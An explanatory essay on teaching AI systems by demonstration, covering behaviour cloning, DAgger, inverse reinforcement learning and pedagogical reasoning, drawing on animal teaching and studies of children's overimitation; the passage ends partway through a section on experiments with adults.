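# Teaching AI systems by demonstration, and what human social learning shows about it

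## What it means to learn from another agent

Learning from demonstration is a way of training an artificial agent by having it observe someone else, usually a person, perform a behaviour. It is an alternative to programming the behaviour directly or letting the agent find it by trial and error. People and many other animals also learn from one another, and biologists and psychologists have argued for decades over how they do it and what counts as teaching.

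A robot with a camera watches a person load a dishwasher. From one evening's loading, it could learn a sequence of movements: plates in the lower rack, glasses in the upper one, door shut. With more work, it might infer some of the purpose, for instance that the dirty side of a plate should face the spray. But many of the person's choices would still be unclear. If she left a wooden spoon by the sink, the robot couldn't tell whether wood doesn't belong in a dishwasher, the rack was full, or she was interrupted. If she knew the robot was learning and wanted it to learn, she might hold the spoon up, set it aside, and do the same with a wooden board before touching anything else. Her movements would be almost the same, but the robot would have much better grounds for concluding that there is a rule about wood.

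Robots can already learn some skills by watching a person. *HOST* (2026), by a team that includes researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Tsinghua University, describes a system that acquires a new manipulation skill from a single video of a person. This takes 29 seconds on average, and the robot then succeeds 62 percent of the time, outperforming a baseline given 50 robot demonstrations per task. The system estimates how far the robot has got in the demonstrated task, predicts what the robot itself would observe as the task continues, and derives actions from that prediction, and none of these steps depends on why the person acted as they did.

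### Agents, rewards and beliefs

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a meerkat, a robot or a piece of software. A state is the situation at a given moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that situation. A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A reward function, written R(s, a), scores states or actions, and so defines what the agent is trying to achieve.

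A Markov decision process puts these together. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

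where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For the dishwasher, the state covers the position of every dish and of the robot's gripper, and the actions are gripper movements. The reward might be one point per clean dish and minus ten per broken one. That reward gives the robot no reason to keep the wooden spoon out of the dishwasher. Omissions like this are one reason people would rather show a machine what they want than write it down.

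An ideal demonstration is a list of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on) that doesn't include the demonstrator's reward function. A learner can copy the actions (behaviour cloning) or try to infer the reward function that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). A video of a person contains even less information, because it doesn't show grip force and a human hand's movements don't map directly onto the actions of a robot's gripper.

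Inference of this kind runs on Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after some data d have come in:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

Here P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the data, P(d | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(d) is the overall probability of the data. Suppose the robot starts with a 25 percent probability that there is a rule against wood, and estimates that people leave the spoon out 90 percent of the time with such a rule and 30 percent of the time without one. After it sees the person leave the spoon out, the probability of the rule is 0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75), or 50 percent.

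The 30 percent figure depends on the demonstrator's purpose. Someone who was teaching, and who knew of no rule about wood, would have little reason to set the spoon aside so pointedly. If the robot knows it is watching a lesson, that figure should be far lower, and seeing the spoon set aside should shift the robot's belief further.

### Social learning, demonstration and teaching

Social learning is learning that draws on observing another individual or the things that individual has produced, such as footprints, half-eaten pine cones or books. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) adopts a similar definition for machines. A demonstration is behaviour that another agent observes and can learn from, whether or not anyone meant it to teach. The agent that produces it is a demonstrator. A teacher is a demonstrator who chooses what to do or show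 in order to help the learner learn. Teaching intent is the aim of changing what a learner knows or can do, rather than just getting the task done.

Biologists would object to the word "aim". Early work on animal teaching took the schoolteacher as its model and made the tutor's intention part of the definition. That effectively confined teaching to human beings, since nobody can easily establish what a cat intends, as Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Lessons from animal teaching*, point out. The way round the problem came from Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*, who defined teaching by conditions that an observer in the field can check. An individual teaches if:

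1. it changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive observer;
2. it pays some cost for this, or at least gains nothing from it immediately;
3. as a result, the observer acquires knowledge or a skill earlier or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or acquires something it would not have learned at all.

Caro and Hauser argued that an animal can meet these conditions without attributing mental states to its pupil, and even without sensitivity to the pupil's changing skill, because natural selection could favour guided instruction that lacks both. The ant *Temnothorax albipennis* seems to be an example. An ant that knows where food is leads a nest-mate there, and runs on quickly only after the follower taps it with its antennae. The trip takes the leader about four times as long as it would alone. Ants sometimes carry a nest-mate instead, which is quicker and would be enough if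 the leader only needed help at the food. But a carried ant usually travels upside down and facing backwards, and Hoppitt and colleagues think it almost certainly learns nothing about the route.

Many psychologists include the intention to teach in their definition of teaching. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, call this the "mentalistic" definition and find that it covers mostly the same behaviour as the functional one. The two definitions differ when teaching fails. A father who explains long division so badly that his daughter learns nothing has taught her on the mentalistic definition but not on the functional one. The functional definition can also include behaviour that the mentalistic one excludes. Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017), in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, distinguish teaching that selection has shaped from teaching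 that follows from the teacher's own belief, right or wrong, about its effect on the learner. They suggest that the special way adults talk to babies may be of the first kind, because it may help infants learn even though the adults have no such purpose in mind.

Caro and Hauser's conditions are a deliberately strict test for teaching. In *Teaching can teach us a lot*, Thornton and McAuliffe (2012) report that Byrne and Rapaport find the test too restrictive. Hoppitt and colleagues accept that it misses some cases, but they also worry that it counts behaviour that is not teaching. A parent that feeds its young does so at some disadvantage to itself and may pass on a taste for certain foods, yet the feeding may have evolved purely as nourishment. For behaviour that would be useful even if the pupil learned nothing, they want further evidence that selection has modified it to promote learning.

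Both definitions are useful for machines. With the functional one, an engineer can test whether a program changes its behaviour when a learner is watching, whether the change makes it perform worse on the task, and whether the learner improves faster. The engineer doesn't have to decide whether the program has a mind. Intention matters because a learner can draw stronger conclusions from an action if it knows that someone chose the action to inform it. For an artificial agent, "intention" need only mean selecting actions by their expected effect on what the learner will know.

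Hoppitt and colleagues make a distinction that engineers could well adopt. Mechanisms of social learning, such as imitation, are processes in the observer, while teaching is something the demonstrator does, so the two vary independently. A pupil can imitate someone who is teaching or someone who is unaware of the pupil, and in their view the pupil's learning process is the same either way. That is true of an animal that simply imitates, but not of a learner that can reason about why the demonstrator acted, as the robot with the wooden spoon might.

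### Four hard cases

When a stranger watches a cook through a window, the cook is demonstrating and the stranger may well learn something, so this is social learning. It isn't teaching on either definition, because the cook would do the same if nobody were watching. The stranger sees the order of the steps and what the result looks like, but has to guess which steps matter and which are habit. If the cook notices the stranger and tilts the pan to give a better view, that begins to look like teaching, unless the cook is trying to attract a customer.

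People pass on a surprising amount by doing their ordinary work where others can watch. Hoppitt and colleagues cite work on Iranian tribal weavers, who hand down rug patterns almost silently, mostly by letting others watch and stepping in only occasionally. Something similar happens in robot training. Hadid and Khandekar (2026), in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, report on Indian factories where workers wear cameras to record how they do their jobs. If a worker does the job as on any other day, the recording shows ordinary task performance, no matter how much someone else wants a robot to learn from it.

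Adult meerkats normally eat prey as soon as they catch it. When there are young pups, they often kill or disable the prey first and bring it to them, and may remove a scorpion's sting. As the pups grow, the adults give them more and more intact prey. According to the University of Cambridge's *Wild meerkats school their young*, the adults also watch the pups, nudge food towards any that ignore it, and fetch back prey that escapes.

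The teacher loses time and occasionally a meal. The pups benefit, as shown by an experiment that the science journalist Milius reported in 2006. Researchers gave some pups live scorpions without stings and others an equivalent amount of hard-boiled egg. After three days, every pup in the scorpion group could subdue a new live scorpion, while two-thirds of the egg group let theirs get away. Caro agreed that the behaviour met his definition.

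Adult meerkats may not intend to teach their pups. When researchers played recordings of older pups' begging calls to groups with young pups, the adults started bringing live prey that the pups were too young to handle. So the adults respond largely to how old the calls sound and don't assess what the pups can do. This behavior functions as teaching, but an intent to teach isn't needed to explain it. A pup given a live scorpion would be wrong to conclude that an adult had judged it ready to handle one.

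Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" in the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, is paid to steer a robot to record training data. He uses controllers to make the robot's arms pour a cup of coffee, checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. A recording takes the place of the observer, which stretches Caro and Hauser's first condition, but he repeats the task only so that something can learn from it.

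Teaching by demonstration also works, at least in some settings. Stanford (2024) described a robot, Mobile ALOHA, that could do a task alone after researchers had steered it through the task about 50 times in a set environment. The condition about immediate gain is better read as a check for some function other than teaching, because counting pay as a gain would disqualify schoolteachers too. Pouring the same cup all day has no other function, so a paid demonstrator can still meet the condition.

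The intention to teach is real but limited, and it is spread across an organisation. Flores intends to produce clean recordings, which his employer intends to use to train robots. TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026; roughly, "For 120 yuan a day, I play 'teacher' to robots") describes Chinese data collectors who are recorded folding clothes and making beds. Other people then review and filter the recordings before training. Choosing good examples is a large part of teaching, but here the people who choose them may not be the people who perform the tasks. An operator who never sees the robot's mistakes also can't adjust the next demonstration to address them.

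The method of recording also matters. Collectors may steer a real robot through a virtual-reality headset, carry a hand-held gripper that logs its own path, or film their own point of view. If they film, the learner still has to translate human hand movements into robot movements. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, found people filming their own housework for pay. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes a cleaning service whose remote operators steer a humanoid around a customer's home, and the company keeps the price low because it wants the data. Both cases fall somewhere between the cook and Flores. The remote operators are cleaning a home and training a robot at the same time, and the best way to clean may not be the best way to train the robot.

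Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of human writing from the web. Hillier and colleagues treat this as arguably a form of imitation, and it counts as social learning because people wrote the text. Those people weren't thinking of AI and changed nothing for the model's sake, so they were not teaching it.

Many of the people who wrote the text that models train on were teaching someone, however. The author of a recipe or a textbook chapter chose its order, emphasis and warnings for a learner, and a model that trains on it is learning from a lesson meant for someone else. These lessons are designed to fill gaps in human knowledge, so they leave out what every human reader already knows. That may be part of the reason why, as MarketWatch describes, no existing body of data specifies how hard a machine should press on a mop.

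A language model that learns by eavesdropping also needs a great deal of text. Hillier and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, an early large language model, was trained on over 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while an average twelve-year-old has been exposed to roughly 100 million. One explanation they consider is that such models reproduce what people wrote without modelling the intent behind it, though they note that researchers disagree about this.

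### Three questions that follow

A learner that sees only behaviour may learn movements that work in one kitchen, or a goal that carries over to another kitchen. The same demonstration is often compatible with several goals.

In *How to learn about teaching* (2014), Kline suggests that teaching may make social transmission more accurate by "narrowing the range of inferences that learners make". It doesn't always help, though. Caldwell and colleagues had people learn to tie knots either by interacting with an experienced partner or by studying finished knots or the stages in between, and the partner helped only with the most complex knots.

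A learner that assumes it is being taught will draw strong conclusions from a demonstration, and they will be wrong if the demonstrator was only getting the job done or was teaching someone else. People run the same risk when they learn from AI systems. Even if each side does learn from the other, it is a separate question whether the exchange makes either one more reliable, and so worth trusting, or only makes it look that way.

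## Copying actions and inferring goals

Someone who watches a neighbour open a stiff jar can copy the way she grips and twists it, or he can notice only that the lid comes off and remove it his own way, with a spoon handle. Psychologists call the first imitation and the second emulation. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, define imitation as learning some specific feature of the form of an act by watching it. In emulation, the observer tries to achieve the same result without attending to how the demonstrator did it. Imitation can succeed even if the observer doesn't know why the method works, but he also copies any pointless steps. Emulation allows him to find a better method, provided he can see what caused what.

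### A box with a useless hole

Horner and Whiten suspected that animals switch between copying actions and inferring goals depending on what they can see. They tested 12 chimpanzees, aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 children, aged three and four, from nurseries in Scotland. A demonstrator showed each one how to get a reward out of a box. She first removed a bolt from the top and pushed a stick into the hole underneath, where it only hit a barrier. Then she opened a door on the front, pushed the stick in there and pulled out the reward.

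One version of the box was opaque and the other was clear. With the clear box, an observer could see that the stick in the top hole never got near the reward. Each chimpanzee or child saw three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two, and then went through the same procedure with the other box. Half of them started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. Horner and Whiten measured what share of all stick insertions went into the useless top hole (medians, in percent):

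| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59 | 6 |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8 | 0 |
| Children, opaque box first | 71 | 80 |
| Children, clear box first | 80 | 75 |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step of using the top hole, then mostly dropped it once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box ignored the top hole, and mostly kept ignoring it when they switched to the opaque one. The children kept using the top hole whether or not they could see inside.

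Two follow-up tests suggest that the chimpanzees understood why the top hole was useless. Given two rakes, they usually pulled the one that would touch the food (a median of 80 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance), and they usually avoided a box with a clear barrier in front of the food (75 percent). It is less certain that they were imitating with the opaque box, because poking sticks into holes comes naturally to chimpanzees and they may have learned only where to poke. However, they also tended to open the door the way the demonstrator had, by lifting or sliding it. The groups were small, with six chimpanzees or eight children for each order of boxes.

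The experimenter had tried to remove the children's reasons to please her. Children in a pilot study had told her they thought the game was about copying, so in the main study she told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker. She then left the room while a hidden camera recorded. Horner and Whiten still suspected that three identical demonstrations made the useless step look deliberate. They contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which the adult said "Oops" after the useless action, and three-year-olds left it out.

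### Why people copy needless steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, gave the behaviour its usual name and a causal explanation. They argued that a child who watches an adult handle a new object comes to believe that the adult's actions are part of how the object works. That would explain why the children in their experiments often kept copying under time pressure and even after direct warnings. Other researchers favour social explanations, in which the child knows that a copied step does nothing but wants to be like the adult, or thinks that this is how one ought to operate the object.

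If the experimenter's presence or the unfamiliar laboratory caused the copying, people should copy less elsewhere. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a real visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor performed both the needless and the necessary steps, took out a note, laughed at it, put everything back and left. Of the 100 people who then got the note out themselves, 84 performed all or part of the needless sequence. Among people who hadn't seen anyone use the box, 18 of 121 did so. Adults copied as much as children, and no participant had realised that it was an experiment. The counts exclude anyone who gave up before reaching the note, but that could hardly explain so large a difference. People evidently copy needless steps even from someone who doesn't seem to be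 teaching them.

Children don't copy needless steps to the same extent everywhere. In *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, Berl and Hewlett (2015) ran a similar task in the Central African Republic with 28 children and 14 adults from the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, and 29 children from the neighbouring Ngandu, who farm. About a third of each group saw no demonstration. Among participants who got the reward, 60 percent of Aka children emulated, compared with 15 percent of Ngandu children, 11 percent of Aka adults and none of the Western children of similar age used for comparison. Ngandu children may have emulated less partly because they go to school and learn to respect their elders' status. *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development* cites further work in subsistence communities that put little emphasis on schooling, where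 children are also considerably less likely to copy needless steps.

Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, in *‘Over-imitation’*, reviewed 54 studies and concluded that over-imitation is flexible and usually functional, since its frequency depends on the task, the demonstrator and the setting. They exclude Horner and Whiten's opaque box from their definition, because a child who can't see inside can't tell that a step is unnecessary. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, are more doubtful about what the studies show as a whole. A common way of scoring gives the same mark to a child who taps the box once and a child who taps it five times, and often ignores the order of the steps. Scoring can't easily explain the large differences in the puzzle-box experiments, but it makes comparisons between laboratories less reliable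 than they seem.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is roughly the machine version of imitation. The data are N pairs of a state and the action that the demonstrator took in it. The learner is a policy π_θ, usually a neural network, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training looks for the θ that minimises

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

The loss is low when the policy gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did. This is ordinary supervised learning, as in teaching a program to label photographs, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the task was completed. A policy cloned from the puzzle-box demonstrator would poke the top hole of the clear box if the demonstrations included that step.

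When a driving policy steers slightly wrong, its next view of the road changes, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph still gets the next one from the same pile. If the demonstrator always kept to the middle of the road, the training data contain few views from near the edge, so the policy steers worse there and drifts further. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

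Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard worst-case bound. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits, the task lasts T steps, and each step incurs a penalty of at most 1. Then the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and in some problems the excess does grow with the square of T.

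Suppose a learner has a chance ε = 0.001 of making a mistake at each step of a run of T = 100 steps, never recovers from a mistake, and incurs a loss of 1 for every step that remains. It makes a mistake in about one run in ten, on average with half the run left, so the expected extra loss is about 5. The bound, T²ε, is 100² × 0.001 = 10, the same order of magnitude. If the learner could recover immediately, each mistake would add a loss of about 1, and the expected total would be Tε = 0.1.

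### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for getting from the first figure towards the second:

1. The expert performs the task, and the computer records the states and actions.
2. A supervised-learning algorithm trains a policy on the recordings.
3. The policy attempts the task, and the computer records the states it gets into. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so that a bad policy doesn't spend all its time in hopeless places.
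4. The expert gives, for each of those states, the action that he or she would have taken there.
5. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, and the experimenters keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

The expert now supplies examples from the situations where the learner goes wrong, which a paid operator who never sees the robot's mistakes can't do.

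In the kart-racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer from the screen image on a track with no barriers. Plain behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and had no examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned controller often got Mario stuck against an obstacle, because its training data had no examples from that position. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck, because their training data included those positions.

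DAgger's guarantee limits the extra cost to about uTε, plus a term that shrinks as the rounds go on. ε is an error rate in states that the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, and the comparison of 10 with 0.1 still holds, up to a constant factor. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

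The quadratic growth is also less general than it looked. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss given above. They proved that the gap in performance between clone and expert grows at most linearly with the length of the task if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learner uses one set of parameters at every step. Under those conditions, querying the expert during training brings no improvement in general. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap didn't widen on longer tasks.

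Their theorem assumes that the learner's family of policies includes the expert's own policy. That assumption probably failed for the kart controller, which computed its steering as a weighted sum of pixel colours, because a human driver almost certainly does something more complicated. People are also inconsistent, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random. They expect interactive training to help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.

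Robot arms raise a different problem. A learner never reproduces a continuous movement exactly, so its success depends on how fast the deviation grows. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that for a policy that acts only on the current state, the error can grow as fast as 2^H over H steps, even when the training error meets the standard bound. One remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short run of actions and carries out several of them before observing again. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), fairly short chunks are enough to keep errors from growing exponentially if the physical system is stable on its own. The 2026 paper finds that policies that make a fresh decision at every step, using slightly old observations, do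 about as well as chunking. The benefit therefore seems to come from predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states rather than from making fewer decisions.

DAgger is demanding for the expert. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) that the expert must label even states that no good driver would ever reach. A person who gives steering commands without controlling the car also reacts late and then over-corrects. Spencer and colleagues describe a less demanding version, in which the learner drives and the person takes over only when necessary, steers the car back on course and then returns control.

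An earlier method, HG-DAgger, trains on the stretches that the person drives, while Spencer and colleagues also use the rest. Their algorithm assumes that the car's behaviour is good enough as long as the person leaves the controls alone. It treats a takeover as evidence that the car had got into a bad state, and the recovery as a nearly optimal way out. The car learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples, or about one minute of human driving. That minute doesn't include the time the person spent watching. The method depends on the person watching, because a supervisor who has looked away also leaves the controls alone, even if the car is driving badly.

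### Inferring the reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the same kind of recordings. The learner can then plan its own way to a high reward, which makes IRL the nearest machine counterpart of emulation. It goes further than emulation in that a reward function also covers trade-offs, such as how much breakage to accept for a faster wash.

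To infer rewards from behaviour, the learner needs a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. Real demonstrators make mistakes, so a common choice is the softmax or Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_R(s, b)).

Q_R(s, a) is the total reward to expect, under reward function R, from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The sum runs over all the actions b that are available in s. The number β states how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each candidate reward function after a demonstration D:

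P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × …

The wooden spoon from the dishwasher example fits this model. With β = 1, suppose that leaving the spoon out is worth 2.2 more than loading it if the person has a rule against wood, and 0.85 less if she has none. The formula gives the earlier figures of 90 and 30 percent. The first evening raises the probability of the rule from 25 to 50 percent, the second to 75, and the third to 90. With β = 0.1, the robot treats her choices as mostly noise, and the first evening raises the probability only to about 28 percent.

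Inferring a reward function takes more work than cloning. The learner has to know or estimate how actions change the world, and solve a planning problem to find Q_R for every candidate reward function R.

A deeper difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, since no action is better than another. Any constant reward has the same effect in a task that never ends. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

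Less obviously, one can assign any number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run, with γ below 1 and the numbers bounded, the additions come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except a term for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. So the new reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the old one, even though the two may look very different.

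The Boltzmann model removes some of this ambiguity. Under a zero reward, each of two actions has probability one half, so the chance that a person leaves the spoon out ten evenings in a row is about one in a thousand. Under the rule against wood, the chance is 35 percent. But doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the size of the rewards can't be inferred separately from β. The Φ terms can't be inferred either, because they shift the value of all actions in a state by the same amount.

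Some ambiguity about a demonstrator's goal is harmless because the possible goals lead to the same actions everywhere. Other ambiguity can cause mistakes when the robot moves to a new kitchen. Suppose that the person always turns the plates to the left, which is where the spray comes from in her dishwasher. "Turn plates to the left" and "turn the dirty side to the spray" explain her actions equally well, but they require opposite actions in a dishwasher that sprays from the right. Watching her load the same dishwasher more times won't show which goal she has. Ng and Russell suggested breaking ties in favour of rewards that make the demonstrator's choices better than the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty on large rewards. That gives a definite answer, but it may not be the person's actual goal. If she could choose what to demonstrate, she could resolve the ambiguity by loading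 a single plate in a dishwasher that sprays from the right.

The same terms help to separate the explanations for copying needless steps. If Lyons and colleagues are right, the child has the wrong model of how the box works and thinks that poking the top hole helps to release the sticker. On the social accounts, the child understands the box, but some of the reward comes from doing things the adult's way. A chimpanzee in front of the clear box skips the poke, as if it were noise. All three interpretations fit the demonstration, so only further evidence can decide between them. Copying that persists after a direct warning somewhat favours the first explanation, since a child who only wanted to please should stop when told to.

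### Robots and language models in 2026

When a person steers a robot by remote control, the recording contains the robot's own actions, which behaviour cloning can use directly. Such recordings are slow and expensive to make. Video of people is plentiful but contains no robot actions to clone.

In *Do as I Do*, Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026) convert ordinary video into movements for a robot hand with several fingers. Their software reconstructs the object's shape and tracks the object and the person's hand through the clip. It then tries many robot movements in a physics simulator and keeps those that best match the reconstruction. The robot's fingers have different proportions from a person's, so the search has to find a grip that suits them, and the result is partly imitation and partly emulation.

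In simulation, this worked for 71 percent of 655 sequences reconstructed from everyday video, compared with 25 percent for the best earlier method. Success meant staying, on average, within 10 centimetres and about 29 degrees of the reconstruction. Most of the gain came from letting the hand find a good grip before the movement starts, while the simulator holds the object in place. People then checked and approved 500 movements, and the team ran ten on a real robot after lining up the starting positions by hand. Each of these is a recording of one movement, so a policy that can handle a cup in a different place would still have to be trained on them.

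Usable video is also scarcer than it seems. Paliwal and colleagues sampled 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection already filtered for hands handling objects. Only 187 showed any meaningful handling, and only 83 (about 4 percent of the sample) passed every check. With a single camera, the software can't always distinguish a hand touching an object from one blocking the view of it. It also reconstructs only the hand and the object, so it leaves out anything else the person was working around.

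*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses human video to train a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. A good enough world model could supply the knowledge of consequences that planning and IRL require. In *HOST*, robots acquire manipulation skills from a single human video, which suggests that they may eventually need very little demonstration.

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and training minimises the loss L(θ) on answers that the developers want the model to copy. Covariate shift is again a problem when the model works as an agent over many steps. For example, a model that fixes software may look for the bug in the wrong file. If the demonstrator went straight to the right file, the demonstration doesn't show how to recover.

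*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) adapts DAgger to language-model agents that work over multiple turns. The student model begins the task and an expert model takes over partway through and finishes it, so the training data include recoveries from the student's own mistakes. Only attempts that pass automatic tests become training data. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the expert for students with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Using a model as the expert removes the main practical objection to DAgger, which is that human experts tire of labelling.

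A language model can also learn from demonstrations in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. A user might paste in three invoices, each with the line that a clerk entered in the accounts, followed by a fourth invoice alone. The model will usually write the line for the fourth. In-context learning has the same ambiguity as IRL, and far less data. If all three invoices are in euros, the examples don't reveal whether the clerk copies the amount as printed or converts it to euros first. A clerk choosing examples for a learner would have included one in dollars.

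## How a helpful teacher changes what an example says

When a knowledgeable helper chooses an example, the choice is also evidence about what the helper left out. If the clerk had picked out the three euro invoices as a lesson, a learner who knew this could conclude that dollars probably need no special treatment, which wouldn't follow if the learner had just found the invoices on a desk.

People make the same inference in conversation. When a guest says he ate some of the cookies, listeners assume that a few are left.

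### A model of teaching by example

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this idea into two equations. The teacher knows the right hypothesis h and has to choose some data d to show the learner:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α.

In pedagogical sampling, the more an example would raise the learner's belief in the truth, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and when α is large the teacher almost always picks the most helpful one.

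The learner applies Bayes's rule, with the teacher's way of choosing as the probability of the data:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ_h′ P_teacher(d | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ that the learner is considering.

Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a literal learner, who assumes that nobody chose the examples to be helpful, and work out which examples would help that learner most. The next step is to model a pragmatic learner, who assumes that the teacher chose the examples this way. The calculation then alternates between teacher and learner until the numbers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people do these steps in their heads, since a simpler process might arrive at the same answer.

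A toy might have only function A, or both A and B, and a learner might think these two possibilities equally likely. A demonstrator can show only A if that is the toy's only function, but can show A, B or both together if the toy has both.

Suppose first that each possible demonstration is equally likely. If a toy has both functions, a demonstration then shows A alone one time in three, so a learner who sees A alone gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4, that the toy has only function A.

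A helpful teacher whose toy has both functions would try not to show A alone, because the literal learner would then give the truth a probability of only 1/4. Showing B, or both, would leave no doubt. With α = 1, the teacher shows A alone, B alone, or both in the ratio 1/4 : 1 : 1, so A alone comes up one time in nine. With α = 2, the 1/4 is squared to 1/16, and A alone comes up one time in 33.

| How the demonstrator chooses | Chance of showing A alone if the toy has both | Probability of "A only" after seeing A alone |
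|---|---|---|
| At random | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Helpfully, α = 1 | 1/9 | 9/10 |
| Helpfully, α = 2 | 1/33 | 33/34 |

The two lower rows come from a single round of reasoning. With α = 1, a second round gives 21/22, a third gives 45/46, and the probability approaches 1 with further rounds.

The learner's answer also depends on what the demonstrator knows. Someone who has discovered only A will show A whether or not the toy also has B, so the learner should keep the probability that the toy has only A at 1/2. If the learner thinks there is an even chance that the demonstrator knows the whole toy and is teaching with α = 1, that probability rises to 9/14, or about 64 percent. The same observation can therefore justify anything from no change of mind to near certainty. If the toy does have B, a learner who mistakes an ignorant demonstrator for an expert teacher with α = 2 would put the chance of B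 at only 3 percent.

### Experiments with adults

Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments, with α fixed at 1. In the first, 18 students saw rectangles on a screen and marked points to help a learner guess where each rectangle was. The computer labelled each point as inside or outside. The model predicts that a teacher will put inside points in opposite corners and outside points just beyond the edge, and the students did much the same. After adjustment for area, 87 percent of their inside points were in corners, and 97 percent of their outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle.

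Other students had to guess the rectangle. Those who believed a teacher had chosen two points inside it tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, while students who had chosen the points themselves did not. The two groups also saw different points, so who chose them may not fully explain the difference.

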